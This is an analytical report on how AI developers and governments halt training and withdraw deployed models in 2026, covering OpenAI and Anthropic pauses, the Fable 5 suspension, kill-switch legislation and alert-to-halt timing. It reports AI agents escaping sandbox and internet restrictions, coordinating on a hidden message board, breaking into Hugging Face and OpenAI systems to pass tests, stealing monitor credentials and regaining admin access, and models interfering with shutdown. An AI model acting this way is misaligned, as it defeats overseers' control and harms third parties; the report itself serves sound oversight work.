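OpenAI and Anthropic both halted some training in 2026. The first halt came after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July. OpenAI described its summer pauses in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) and *Path to Astra* (2026). It paused again in September, after an agent in a training run got past the company's internet restrictions. Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026) quotes the terms of that pause, and The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports how it ended.

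| Halt | What stopped | What kept running | Condition for resuming |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, July and August | First, inference in research clusters for runs that could execute code or reach the internet with tools; then, for two weeks, RL training of the latest models intended for release | Smaller-scale training and evaluations | OpenAI checked each workload against new isolation and monitoring rules |
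| OpenAI, largest RL run, until August 28 | One run, held back for longer than the others | Smaller-scale work under stricter controls | New safety and security requirements in place |
| OpenAI, September 20 to October 1 | The affected run, for good; later, other work on the most capable models | Less capable models and, apparently, service to customers | Proof that the gap was closed, and further attacks on its own defenses |
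| Anthropic, August | Higher-risk RL environments for unreleased models, for several weeks; outside cybersecurity tests of those models and, briefly, internal ones | Lower-risk environments, by implication | A new classifier in the environments; manual review for some |

All of these pauses were narrower than "a pause in training" suggests. OpenAI's two-week pause applied to one kind of training on one group of models, and on September 1 it was still holding back some smaller experimental runs. In July it first cut off the models that could act through tools, then fairly quickly restored a more limited way to run code. Anthropic's pause was narrower still, and by August 31 most of its RL had resumed, while some high-risk environments remained off.

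The September pause was the broadest, but its wording is ambiguous. OpenAI said it would pause "all other training, evaluation, and inference with tool-use (defined broadly)" for its most capable models. If "with tool-use" applies to the whole list, pretraining could have continued. If it applies only to inference, all training of those models stopped, which is how Business Standard reported it. When OpenAI resumed, it mentioned RL training and internal inference, which fits the first reading better. A legal order with the same wording would leave the developer to choose between the two readings.

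The length of the pause is also unclear. OpenAI counted eleven days, which puts the start on September 20, the day of the incident. But by its own account, it stopped the affected run first and decided on the wider pause afterwards, so most of the work probably stopped for less than eleven days. The company never restarted the affected model. The Romanian report *OpenAI suspendă activitățile de antrenare ale celor mai avansate modele AI*, from Mediafax, says OpenAI planned a new run instead, with additional alignment measures and tests.

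In every case the company wrote the conditions for resuming and decided when it had met them. Before October 1 OpenAI tested its defenses, fixed the flaws it found and improved its shutdown systems, because the September run had failed to stop automatically and staff had to stop it by hand. It also resumed without internet access. Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* reports that this will last until better safeguards "justify broader internet access", but OpenAI did not say what those would be. Outsiders had little way to check the repairs. Earlier in the year, the evaluation organizations METR and Redwood Research had found other weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that OpenAI told them it had patched every one that affected its production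 safeguards, but they had not verified this when they published their findings on October 22.

Anthropic also postponed a run: on November 30 its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that pretraining of the company's next model would start in January instead of November, a delay of six weeks or more. The company wanted the time mainly to protect the model's weights better and to work on its alignment. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces a passage in which Amodei says that no incident prompted the delay. He calls six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

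A delay like this is the easiest kind of halt to carry out, because there are no workers to stop and no unsaved work to lose, but it is also the hardest to verify. A critic writing in Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original start date or will see the real one. The critic accepts that there probably was some delay, because Anthropic had already disclosed one of "more than a month" in its stock-market filing of October 26, where a false statement carries legal risk. The filing does seem to be decent evidence of a delay, but not of what Anthropic did with the time.

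### Promises to pause

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen AI companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, pledged in writing not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below thresholds they set themselves.

Anthropic had committed to pause the training of powerful models if their capabilities outgrew its ability to control them, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). It dropped this commitment in February 2026, arguing that the world could end up less safe if one developer paused while less careful ones went ahead. Anthropic had always reserved the right to revise its policy and had warned that it might do so if other developers did not make similar commitments. The promise was therefore weaker than many readers supposed, but Anthropic still had to withdraw it publicly before acting against it.

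The new policy lists public goals for security, alignment and safeguards, and calls for a risk report every three to six months. Anthropic says that missing the goals would "reflect poorly" on it, but also that they are "no hard commitments", as GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* notes. Anthropic has halted or delayed training since the policy changed, though no promise required it. This is some evidence that the old wording was not essential for a pause, but a regulator can learn little from a voluntary pause about when the next one would come.

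The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its policy on dangerous capabilities, called for a halt to further development of any model that reached the "Critical" level until OpenAI had specified adequate safeguards. On August 7, 2026, OpenAI determined that its unreleased model Astra might have reached that level in cybersecurity. It then applied its strictest security rules to work on Astra and paused the many workloads that did not yet meet them, while others continued. On September 1 it confirmed that Astra was at the Critical level and judged the safeguards sufficient for release. The partial halt may have satisfied the policy, but OpenAI itself assessed both the danger and the safeguards.

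OpenAI's most specific promise is an operating rule for its own staff. When its monitoring finds a likely violation of a critical security boundary, the system pages the safety, security and research teams. If they cannot show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false, they are "expected to pause the activity". Fortune (2026) called this an automatic pause, but OpenAI describes people doing the pausing. The rule applies to one activity at a time and does not cover when to stop a whole training program. Within those limits, it is better than the broader promises because it specifies a trigger, a deadline and the people responsible, and puts the burden of proof on those who want to continue.

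Amodei's November essay contains a much vaguer promise. He calls a general pause in AI development infeasible and undesirable, and says he believes that companies can build AI safely, but adds that "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop" (Ortutay, 2026, *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*). The old policy required Anthropic to pause when its safeguards fell behind a particular model, whereas under this promise it would stop only if it lost confidence that companies can build AI safely.

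The essay also announced a narrower rule that bars Anthropic, for 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, from using it for research that makes later models more capable. Alignment, security and safety work is still allowed, and the company decides which research the rule covers. Amodei wants Congress to impose a similar wait of 60 to 90 days on every frontier developer, and to block the training of models that pass certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety.

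## Withdrawing a model from its users

Halting a training run mainly affects the developer. Withdrawing a model already in service also disrupts its customers, and it requires stopping copies on many machines, some of which belong to other companies.

### The path of a request

Each request from a customer's software includes the name of a model and an access key, a secret string that identifies the customer's account. The request reaches a gateway, a program that checks the key, the account's permissions and its rate limits. A router then passes the request to servers that run the model, usually in a nearby region with spare capacity. Each region has many replicas, each a group of chips that together hold a complete copy of the weights in memory.

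The quickest way to stop the model is to make every gateway refuse requests that name it. The new setting usually reaches all the gateways within seconds or minutes. Engineers normally send out such changes one region at a time to contain mistakes, so a stop command needs its own route that skips those stages. Refusing new requests does not stop work already accepted. A chat answer will finish in a minute or so, and an agent will fail at its next step, because each step is a new request. But many providers accept large batches of requests to process over the following day, and these wait in a queue behind the gateway until someone cancels them.

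A less disruptive option is to reroute requests to an older version of the model. Customers often request a model by a general name that the developer points at its latest version. If the developer changes where that name points in the router, most customers' software keeps working, though the answers it receives may change.

To be sure that the model has stopped, the operator must also shut down its replicas. The software that manages them replaces any that stop, so the operator has to set the required number of replicas to zero in every region. This also cuts off anyone who bypasses the public gateway, such as the developer's own researchers.

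Revoking a customer's access key cuts that customer off from every model, so it is a poor way to withdraw just one. Revoking the keys that servers use to read the model's weights from storage works better. Without those keys, no new replica can start, even if someone restores the old settings by mistake. Replicas that already have the weights in memory will keep running, so this step only works if operators also shut those down.

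### Copies on other companies' machines

If a partner runs the service, as Amazon does with Bedrock, the developer can only ask it to withdraw the model. Amazon seems to have reacted quickly on June 12. The time stamp on IsDown's copy of its notice, apparently in UTC, converts to 9:26 p.m. Eastern time, four hours after the government's order and half an hour before Willison's script recorded the first refusal from Anthropic's own API. However, the notice gives no completion time.

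Some customers, such as banks and government agencies, may want to run a model on their own machines. The developer can encrypt the weights and have the software renew a license at fixed intervals, so that the model stops when the developer refuses a renewal. With daily renewals, a copy can run for up to a day after the developer revokes its license. Shorter intervals reduce this delay, but a fault in the license server will then cut off legitimate customers. In a facility with no outside connection, somebody has to carry the renewals in by hand, so intervals of weeks or months are more likely. A skilled administrator might also disable the license check. This method does not work for weights that anyone can download, because those copies run without renewals.

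The developer may then depend on the customer to stop the model, and many customers are probably unprepared. In a Kiteworks survey of 459 security and compliance professionals, reported by ITPro, 79 percent had no tested way to shut down an active AI agent in real time. Kiteworks sells security products and asked about agents, not installed models, so the figure is only a rough guide.

### What to prepare

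*Deployment corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023), a report for the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, contains the most detailed public plan for withdrawing a model from its users. The plan adapts the procedures that security teams use for computer break-ins, and it covers only models whose developer still controls access.

Withdrawing a model starts with an inventory. O'Brien and colleagues recommend that developers record who can use the model and by what means, who else holds the full weights, and where each copy runs. For an emergency, each entry also needs the name of someone who can stop that copy at night. The inventory would be valuable to a thief, so few people should be able to read it, but they must be able to open it when the company's systems are down.

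The contract with a partner cloud should let the developer stop its model in every region without waiting for the partner to review the reasons. It should also set a response time and cover companies that resell the model. Customer contracts need a clause allowing sudden restrictions. O'Brien and colleagues note that many service contracts guarantee a minimum uptime, and a developer that owes compensation for every hour offline has a reason to bring a dangerous model back early. They suggest making exceptions for emergencies and agreeing on refunds in advance, so that the cost doesn't discourage a justified shutdown.

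Customers for whom an interruption could be dangerous should agree on a fallback with the developer in advance, such as continued access for a short list of approved customers, an earlier model, ordinary software or human staff. The developer should also sort its customers by urgency. O'Brien and colleagues recommend that it contact safety-critical users first and directly, while an email and a public notice may be enough for individual subscribers.

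The AI Kill Switch Act would require a company under a shutdown order to notify "each operator or user" as far as practicable. A developer knows its direct customers but often not the people who use those customers' products. Netlify, a web-hosting company, resells access to models through its own gateway. Its notice that requests to Fable 5 were failing, reproduced in Pingoru's *Netlify incident* (2026), went up at 4:25 a.m. Eastern on June 13, more than six hours after Anthropic's API began refusing them.

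### Measures short of withdrawal

O'Brien and colleagues sort the available measures into five groups: restrictions on users, limits on how often anyone can use the model, restrictions on its capabilities, restrictions on its uses, and shutdown. A developer can combine them. The AI Kill Switch Act has a shorter list, which the secretary of homeland security would have to consider when writing the rule.

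| Measure | In the AI Kill Switch Act? | Too weak when | Too costly when |
|---|---|---|---|
| Block accounts or groups | Yes, including patterns of use | The attackers are many, unknown or able to open new accounts | One account serves a whole company |
| Keep only approved customers (an allowlist) | Not by name | An intruder takes over an approved account, or the model itself misbehaves | Nearly all the excluded users are harmless |
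| Limit requests, users or applications | Yes, and computing power too | A single answer can do the damage | Legitimate agents need thousands of calls |
| Disable or filter a capability | Yes | Nobody can yet describe what to block | Harmless work closely resembles the harmful kind |
| Forbid high-stakes uses | No | The developer doesn't know what customers do with the model | Those users have no substitute |
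| Return to an earlier version | Yes | The earlier version has the same flaw | Customers depend on what the new version added |
| Withdraw the model | Yes | Someone else holds a copy | A safety-critical service has no fallback |

Request limits work when the harm grows with the number of requests. *Deployment corrections* describes a hypothetical case in which a company raises its hourly limit, making autonomous agents practical because they no longer stall a few minutes into every hour. Some users then run them for hacking and political manipulation. Restoring the old limit hampers the agents while emergency services keep full access. The same limit would not stop someone who needs only one set of instructions for a biological weapon.

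Filters, by contrast, can block a single dangerous answer. But their designers have to know what to look for, and filters also block innocent requests. Anthropic acknowledged that the classifier it built to bring back Fable 5 flags harmless coding and debugging requests more often than before. The company sends blocked requests to an older model, Opus 4.8, which reduces the disruption for users. Retraining a model to refuse is slower, and O'Brien and colleagues note that the usual method steers the model away from dangerous outputs without removing its ability to produce them.

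An allowlist keeps a model available to the most important customers, but the company has to prepare it before the emergency. It is also less safe than it looks. In another hypothetical case, a company decides not to keep serving its approved customers because attackers could break into their accounts. In a third, the company cuts off everyone except a few essential users, who keep receiving strange answers to about 15 percent of their requests. The staff examine these exchanges, conclude that somebody has hacked the service, and shut down the model, partly because they don't know the cause. Later tests show that the model itself was responsible. A partial cutoff can therefore produce useful evidence even when it fails, if staff monitor the remaining traffic and can impose stricter measures without delay.

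The bill's list is better because it includes cutting the computing power allotted to a model, which the compute provider can also do, and moving customers to an earlier version. O'Brien and colleagues mention earlier versions as a fallback but leave them out of their list of measures. The bill doesn't mention allowlists or restrictions on high-stakes uses, though a broad reading of "altering" user access could include an allowlist.

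The two lists differ most in their final steps. O'Brien and colleagues include deleting the model, while the bill would require a company under an order to preserve the weights and usage records. The bill's approach seems right for the first weeks, when investigators need the evidence. O'Brien and colleagues also suggest keeping a withdrawn model out of service until independent reviewers approve its return. The bill has no such provision and, apart from appeals against the order, doesn't set out how a shutdown ends.

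### The GPT-4o rollback

In April 2025, OpenAI returned to an earlier version of GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. An update that finished rolling out on April 25 had made the model sycophantic. It flattered users and endorsed their doubts, anger and impulsive plans. OpenAI explained a week later that some expert testers had thought the model seemed slightly off, but that it released the update because its formal tests and trial users' reactions were good.

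By Sunday OpenAI had decided the update was a mistake. Late that night it changed the system prompt, the instructions a developer places before every conversation, and this removed much of the problem. On Monday it began fully restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours because engineers wanted to keep the service stable.

The faulty version was in use for about four days, and the decision to remove it took longer than the removal. Neither the bill nor O'Brien and colleagues list changing the system prompt by name. Changing the prompt is probably the quickest way to alter a model's behavior everywhere, and also one of the least reliable, since a model may not follow its instructions. A day-long rollback was acceptable for a model that flattered people but would be far too slow for one that was helping someone attack a hospital. In that case, the company would have to refuse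 requests first and restore the older version afterwards.

OpenAI could do this because it still had the previous version and enough chips to run it. Customers kept a working product throughout.

### The suspension of Fable 5

Customers lost access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026 after Howard Lutnick, the US commerce secretary, signed an order barring Anthropic from giving foreign nationals access to them without a license. Anthropic couldn't check nationality, so it chose to cut off everybody.

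The law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two legal grounds in Lutnick's letter. One is a provision of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other is a regulation that lets the Commerce Department require a license when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence services in countries such as China or Russia. The firm considers it unprecedented to use these grounds for a worldwide requirement covering every foreign person.

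The factual basis for the restrictions is harder to establish. A Reuters report in the Miami Herald (2026) describes Lutnick's concern that military intelligence users in China, Russia or elsewhere could deploy the models. News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a reprint of a Bloomberg story, reports that he did not explain why the restrictions were necessary. The two reports are compatible, since Lutnick could name a danger without giving evidence for it. Anthropic complained in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that it had received only verbal evidence and had to infer that the concern was a way to bypass Fable 5's safeguards.

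*White House lifts export control on Anthropic* (Gold, 2026) reports that the evidence came from Amazon, and Anthropic later confirmed this. Amazon's researchers had found prompts that led Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code that demonstrated an attack. When Anthropic then tested other models, several weaker ones found the same vulnerabilities, and every model could produce the same demonstration. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this result, but if it is correct, the suspension gave little protection because those other models stayed available.

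The order also didn't fit the problem. A bypass works equally well for an American criminal, and the order would have let him keep using the model. If the concern was foreign military intelligence, a ban that covered Canadian office workers was much wider than necessary. S&P Global (2026) reports that Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Commerce Department's export-control bureau, told a House committee in July that no interagency review had preceded the order and that none was required. A review by officials with technical knowledge might have noticed the mismatch, though it would also have taken time.

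Anthropic's other models stayed in service. Mythos 5 already had an allowlist of cyber-defense partners, but it didn't help because it approved whole organizations, while the order restricted access by nationality, and the partners presumably employed foreigners. Lutnick's next letter, on June 26, let the organizations on an attached list and their foreign employees use Mythos 5, and restored access for Anthropic's own foreign staff, according to the terms quoted in Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026).

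On June 30 Lutnick withdrew the remaining controls. Frenkel and Swanson report in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's most powerful AI models* that Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks and address them, to work with the government on standards for these and future models, and to report malicious activity. Lutnick reserved the right to reconsider if Anthropic broke its commitments or circumstances changed. The government approved the return on the basis of these commitments and the new classifier, which Anthropic had built by then, but nobody has published a test that the classifier had to pass.

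The controls lasted 18 days. McCann (2026), in *Anthropic Restores Fable 5 and Mythos*, counts 19 because users did not get Fable 5 back until July 1. It was available at first only on Anthropic's own platforms, with Amazon, Google and Microsoft to follow as quickly as possible. The models were withdrawn in one evening but returned in stages over several days.

### Who bears the cost

Anthropic had a fallback ready for people using its own products. According to the Estonian site AM.ee's *USA käsib Anthropicul välismaalased parimatest AI mudelitest eemal hoida* (2026), new sessions opened with the user's default model or Opus 4.8, while existing Fable 5 sessions ended in an error. Businesses that called Fable 5 through the API got only errors and advice to switch to another model. Not switching them automatically was probably the right choice, since software written for one model can fail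 unnoticed when another model answers, but it meant that each business had to repair its own product on a Friday night.

The suspension may also have disrupted the fallback model, Opus 4.8. IsDown's *We've suspended access to Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5* (2026) dates Anthropic's notice to 8:50 p.m. Eastern, about an hour before Willison's script was first refused. IsDown's incident list (2026) shows elevated errors on Opus 4.8 at 10:03 p.m., four minutes after that refusal, and again on several later days. A surge of users moving from Fable 5 would explain the first errors, but Anthropic gave no cause, and its models had also had errors before the suspension. On June 23, The Next Web's *Claude's latest wobble lands in a worse week* (2026) reported another fault across several Claude models.

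A developer that wants a fallback to absorb such a surge at once must pay for idle chips. Keeping an older version running on 1,000 spare chips would cost about $26 million a year at $3 per chip-hour. The developer could instead store the older version's weights, at almost no cost, and load them in an emergency onto the chips freed by the withdrawal, but customers would get errors while the replicas started.

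The disruption in June was probably mild compared with what withdrawing an older model would cause. Anthropic wrote that it had deployed Fable 5 to "hundreds of millions of people", but the model was three days old, so few businesses could have rebuilt their work around it. O'Brien and colleagues note that Microsoft withdrew its chatbot Tay after 16 hours and Meta withdrew its science model Galactica after three days, and they worry that companies will hesitate much more once customers depend on a model. OpenAI faced pressure from such customers in August 2025, when it replaced GPT-4o in ChatGPT with GPT-5. So many users protested that it brought the old model back for paying customers within days, although users had lost only a familiar product and had a newer one in its place.

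Even so, Legion LegalTech, a Fable 5 customer with employees in Canada, sued to overturn the order, arguing among other things that it exceeded the government's legal powers. Britain's minister for AI, Kanishka Narayan, said the suspension had also affected British customers and linked it to the country's need for its own technology.

Customers can partly protect themselves. Gartner's *The U.S. Kill Switch Act Demands Vendor-Agnostic Agentic AI* (2026) advises companies to route their requests through an intermediate layer of software, so that they can switch models without rewriting everything that depends on them. Gartner sells such advice, but the reasoning is sound. Companies must also test their instructions and safety checks on the substitute, and repeat the tests whenever either model changes, which is harder than installing the layer. Small firms, which ITPro describes as more likely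 to rely on a single frontier model, are the least able to afford this.

The easiest substitute for a withdrawn model is usually an older one from the same developer, but it will not help if the whole company goes offline. A model from a second American developer covers that case, though the government may restrict both developers at once. In the same month as the Fable 5 order, the White House asked OpenAI to limit its new GPT-5.6 to a small group of approved partners. An open-weight model on the customer's own servers is the hardest for anyone else to withdraw, but the customer needs the hardware and staff to run it and becomes responsible for stopping it.

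For some work, the only adequate fallback is a person. A hospital that has used a model to sort urgent messages for two years can return to human sorting only if it still has enough nurses who know how to do it, and keeping them in practice uses up some of the savings that justified using the model. O'Brien and colleagues think that in a few areas, such as decisions to launch nuclear weapons, limiting the role of AI from the start may be safer than relying on a fallback.

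## How long it takes to get from an alert to a halt

Withdrawing Fable 5 on June 12 took almost nine hours from the government's first phone call, even though the problem was already known. When a model's own actions are causing the damage, discovering the problem can take longer than everything else.

The time to halt runs from the first sign of trouble until the last copy the developer controls has stopped. It has five parts. Detection ends when an alert reaches someone who can act on it. During verification, staff find out whether the alert is real. The decision ends when a person with authority orders the stop. During execution, the scheduler, gateway or cloud partner carries out the order. During confirmation, staff check that nothing is still running and that the passwords and keys the model held no longer work.

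These steps mostly happen one after another, so the time to halt is roughly the sum of their durations, and a step that takes days matters far more than steps that take minutes. If an alert comes a week late, doubling the speed of the kill command makes almost no difference.

### OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could attack software, and had switched off some safeguards to measure their full ability. It meant to keep the agents off the internet and apart from one another, but they got around both restrictions. Some broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, while looking for ways to pass tests they could not solve.

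In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), Wijk and Cotra of METR and Greenblatt of Redwood Research count roughly 1,200 agents that used an improvised message board and about 700 that joined the attack. Their investigation did not cover OpenAI's response, so most of the times below come from the technical report that OpenAI published on August 26. The time of the last action at Hugging Face comes from that company's own reconstruction.

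| Time (UTC) | What the agents did | What people did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | Used a message board and reached the internet without permission | A team inside OpenAI saw an agent doing this |
| June 27 | Probed OpenAI's research network | A monitoring tool raised an alert; on-call staff let the test continue |
| July 4–5 | Overloaded an internal software service until it failed | Staff found that agents had taken it over, shut it down and revoked their credentials |
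| July 7 | | OpenAI resumed its cybersecurity tests |
| July 8, 00:06 | Reached the internet again | |
| July 11, 16:07 | Ran their first command on a Hugging Face server | |
| July 13, 14:14 | Took their last recorded action against Hugging Face | Hugging Face cut off their access |
| July 16 | | Hugging Face announced the intrusion without knowing whose agents were responsible |
| July 19, 12:03 | Used internal accounts at OpenAI in unusual ways | The monitoring tool raised an alert |
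| July 19, 17:37 | | OpenAI began stopping the test runs |
| July 20 | | OpenAI connected its alert to the Hugging Face intrusion |
| July 29 | | OpenAI shut down the last known checkpoint of the model family |

Hugging Face stopped the attack on its own systems almost six days before the alert that led OpenAI to act. Many of the agents' runs had already ended on July 12, and Wijk and colleagues do not know why. On July 17 OpenAI contacted Hugging Face about the intrusion, but only as a customer worried about its own data.

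About 193 hours passed between the first command on a Hugging Face server and the first stop at OpenAI, and nearly 188 of them (97 percent) came before the July 19 alert. Halving the detection time would have saved almost four days, while halving OpenAI's response time would have saved less than three hours.

Even this overstates how well OpenAI's monitoring worked, because agents set off the alert by intruding further into OpenAI's own network, not by attacking Hugging Face. If they had left that network alone, OpenAI would probably have learned of the attack from Hugging Face, which had found the address of an OpenAI server while investigating.

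Detection can take much longer. OpenAI's agents reportedly entered an online portal of Medicare, the US government's health insurance program for older people, in June 2026, and the company reportedly learned of it only in August. If those dates are right, detection took between one and three months, during which even a perfect shutdown mechanism would not have been used.

### Three alerts on three weekends

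Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed some warning signs and failed to act on others. Better detection would not have been enough, because staff had seen the problem before.

On June 27, the monitoring tool raised an alert, and responders correctly traced the activity to the cybersecurity test and to agents using a shared service as a message board. The on-call staff then advised that there was no need to stop the run. The agents had taken over the service the day before, and they kept control of it for another week.

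On July 5 OpenAI took the service offline, closed the route the agents had used, and rebuilt the service. But the leaders in charge did not know about the message board or understand why it mattered, although a team had seen it in May and responders had seen it again in June. They therefore treated the takeover as an ordinary security fault in one piece of software. Tests resumed two days later, before OpenAI had found the cause, and about a day after that the agents got back on the internet by another route.

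The July 19 alert came at 5:03 on a Sunday morning in San Francisco. Staff began stopping the runs five hours and 34 minutes later. OpenAI does not say when somebody first read the alert or who ordered the stop, so it is unclear how much of that time was spent verifying the alert and how much deciding what to do. All three alerts came on a weekend, which may have slowed the responses, though a company can plan for weekends.

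The delay on July 19 mattered because the agents were still gaining access. Less than three hours after the alert, they had read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the monitoring tool that raised the alert. About an hour later, they had full control of one of the machines the test environment ran on. A pause within an hour of the alert would have come before both.

### What remained after the first stop

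Stopping the runs did not undo what the agents had set up. During the first hours of July 20, responders shut down six groups of programs that the agents had started, disabled 311 storage areas used for messages and removed 22 administrator accounts. They also had to wipe compromised machines and rebuild the cluster, its database and its storage. This work is part of the halt because accounts that an agent created still work after the agent stops. A signing key stolen earlier in the incident was still valid on July 19, and agents running a different model used it to regain administrator access.

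OpenAI could not do all of the cleanup itself. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes rebuilding the affected machines, replacing stolen credentials and starting to replace other secrets more broadly as a precaution. By the time OpenAI called about credentials it had found in the agents' files, Hugging Face had already replaced two of them. In an update to its first public notice, OpenAI (2026) reported that the agents had also used exposed passwords or keys for four accounts on other services, so OpenAI had to notify the companies that ran those services.

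The research model behind most of the attack took even longer to shut down. By July 23, staff had reported that everything running on that family of models had stopped, and OpenAI had locked down the weights. But OpenAI says it stopped all training and inference related to the model and its derivatives on July 25. On July 29 it shut down one more checkpoint from the family, a low-traffic one that staff had identified only after July 23. A complete inventory might have shortened this last step from days to hours.

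The length of the halt therefore depends on where the clock starts and stops. It took five and a half hours to get from the July 19 alert to the first stopped run, and ten days to get from the alert to the last checkpoint. Counted from the sighting in late May, getting to the last checkpoint took about nine weeks. A law that requires a halt "within six hours" would let a company choose the most favorable of these measures, so the law should set separate limits for the first stop and the last copy and state which event starts the clock. If the clock starts only when an incident is confirmed, companies have a reason to delay confirming it.

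### OpenAI's 30-minute rule

OpenAI responded in August with a rule that staff should pause an activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false. The monitors that raise these alerts check a model's actions and written reasoning. They page staff at any hour for the most severe alerts, and those staff may end the experiment themselves.

OpenAI's stated goal is to notify staff within 30 minutes of its monitors flagging something, so another half hour may pass before that clock starts. A pause could therefore meet both targets and still begin an hour after the monitors flagged the behavior. Neither target limits how long a monitor takes to detect the behavior or how long a pause takes to reach every machine. OpenAI is building tools to find and stop tests across the company by type, agent or task, which should make pauses faster to carry out.

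Responders to the June 27 alert established that the activity was real but did not think it serious enough to stop the run. Under the new rule, that finding would have led to a pause, provided the alert counted as severe enough for the rule to apply. The alert was an ordinary security one about network probing, and OpenAI was still working on a framework for classifying severity when it published the technical report.

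According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the monitoring it uses now would have alerted security staff over a day before the agents got into Hugging Face. This is plausible, since the agents had been back on the internet for more than three days by then. OpenAI already had such monitors but had not run them on these tests. It now requires them whenever models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol use tools in reinforcement learning or evaluations. For Astra-class models, it also requires them during ordinary use with tools.

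The claim is weaker as a forecast. In its reviews after the breach, OpenAI tuned its monitors to the behavior that had occurred. If the deployed version includes that tuning, the company tested it on the same incident it had been tuned on. The monitors might take much longer to page someone about an unfamiliar kind of misbehavior.

OpenAI also told two House Democrats, Greg Casar and Doris Matsui, in a September 2 letter that its engineers were building automated shutdown capabilities (The Next Web, 2026). Casar had led dozens of members in asking for information about the breach. In a reply published by his office, he called OpenAI's response "insufficient" because it did not include the logs. The logs would let an outsider check when staff opened each alert and how long the decision took.

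### Halt unless cleared, or continue unless confirmed

The 30-minute rule is a version of "halt unless cleared". Before August, OpenAI in effect followed the opposite rule, "continue unless confirmed", which lets a run go on until somebody shows that it is dangerous. The choice between them depends on whether false alarms or delays do more harm.

Suppose an alert concerns a test running on 1,000 chips that cost $3 an hour each. After 30 minutes, staff still can't tell whether the alert is real and need five more hours, about as long as OpenAI's response took on July 19. If they pause the test and the alert is false, the five idle hours cost $15,000. If they let the test continue and the alert is real, the agents have five more hours to do damage, at an assumed $1 million an hour in investigation, repairs and harm to others.

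Now suppose 100 such alerts arrive in a year and only one is real. "Halt unless cleared" costs 99 × $15,000, or about $1.5 million, and "continue unless confirmed" costs $5 million. Pausing is the better rule here even though it is wrong 99 times out of 100. More generally, if a pause costs C dollars an hour, continued misbehavior costs H dollars an hour and p is the share of alerts that are real, then pausing is cheaper when

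p × H > (1 − p) × C, or p > C / (C + H)

In the example, the threshold is 0.3 percent, or about one real alert in every 330. The threshold does not depend on how long the investigation takes. A slower investigation makes either mistake worse but does not change which rule is better.

The answer does depend on how much the pause stops. If the same alerts paused a whole training run on 100,000 chips, an idle hour would cost $300,000 and the threshold would rise to 23 percent. The 99 false alarms would cost about $149 million and delay the run by almost three weeks. A developer that can cut off the suspect agents and leave the rest running can act on weak evidence. If it can only pause everything at once, it will need very accurate alerts or will ignore many of them.

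The $1 million is an assumption, and damage rarely grows at a steady rate. On July 19 the agents reached more valuable systems as the hours passed, which makes an early pause worth more than the formula gives. For a model that helps run a hospital, C would also have to include the harm to patients from an interruption, and it might be safer to switch the hospital to a fallback before pausing the model.

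People can also weaken the rule without breaking it. A responder who has cleared 99 false alarms may clear the next alert too quickly, especially if a pause would delay a colleague's project. The requirement to determine "conclusively" that an alert is false guards against this only if somebody later checks the cleared alerts. Drills with planted alerts could help estimate how often responders dismiss alerts that signal a real problem.

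Waiting until staff understand what is happening is hard to justify when many agents are involved. Wijk and colleagues spent six days at OpenAI and used about $400,000 in computing credits to study the attack. They had around 1,300 transcripts, many of them extremely long, and still could not explain why so many runs had ended on July 12. Responders in the middle of an incident will know less, so a rule that requires a full explanation before a halt would seldom allow the halt to happen in time.

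### Automatic halts

Agents can do a lot in even 30 minutes. Hugging Face recovered about 17,600 of the attackers' actions over four and a half days, an average of 163 an hour. At that rate, agents would take about 80 actions in the 30 minutes people spend deciding whether an alert is false. The pace varied between quiet periods and bursts, and an agent may need only a few actions to do something irreversible.

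OpenAI says its "end goal" is "fully autonomous shutdown procedures for severe issues". It is also working on a simpler step, which would end a test automatically if the paged staff do not respond within a short time. The test would then stop even if nobody is awake, and anyone who does respond could still overrule the alarm. This step may be the most useful improvement for the money, because it needs only a timer and a working stop command.

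Some automatic halts are already in use at a smaller scale. OpenAI describes a monitor that can pause a session and prompt the user to review it, who can let the work continue if the alarm was false. OpenAI also offers API customers monitoring that can stop a conversation, but warns that it can miss problems and flag legitimate work. This monitoring runs alongside the model rather than checking each action beforehand, so a harmful action may finish before the conversation stops.

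A pause of this kind suits automation because it affects little and is easy to reverse. Stopping a whole model for every customer is riskier to automate, because a fault in a monitor could cause a worldwide outage, and somebody who learned what triggers the shutdown could cause one deliberately. Having people make that decision is probably worth an hour's delay, provided that automatic measures have already cut the suspect agents off from tools and the network.

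Automatic halts can fail, as OpenAI's did in September, so a company also needs people who know how to stop a run by hand.

Palisade Research, which tests the behavior of AI systems, has found that some models interfere with their own shutdown in experiments, so a halt must not depend on anything the model can change. The stop command should come from a separate system, using credentials that are never stored in the model's environment. On July 19 OpenAI's agents gained administrator access to the research cluster that supported their test environment, and they could have interfered with any stop mechanism that depended on that cluster.

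## Cutting power to a data center

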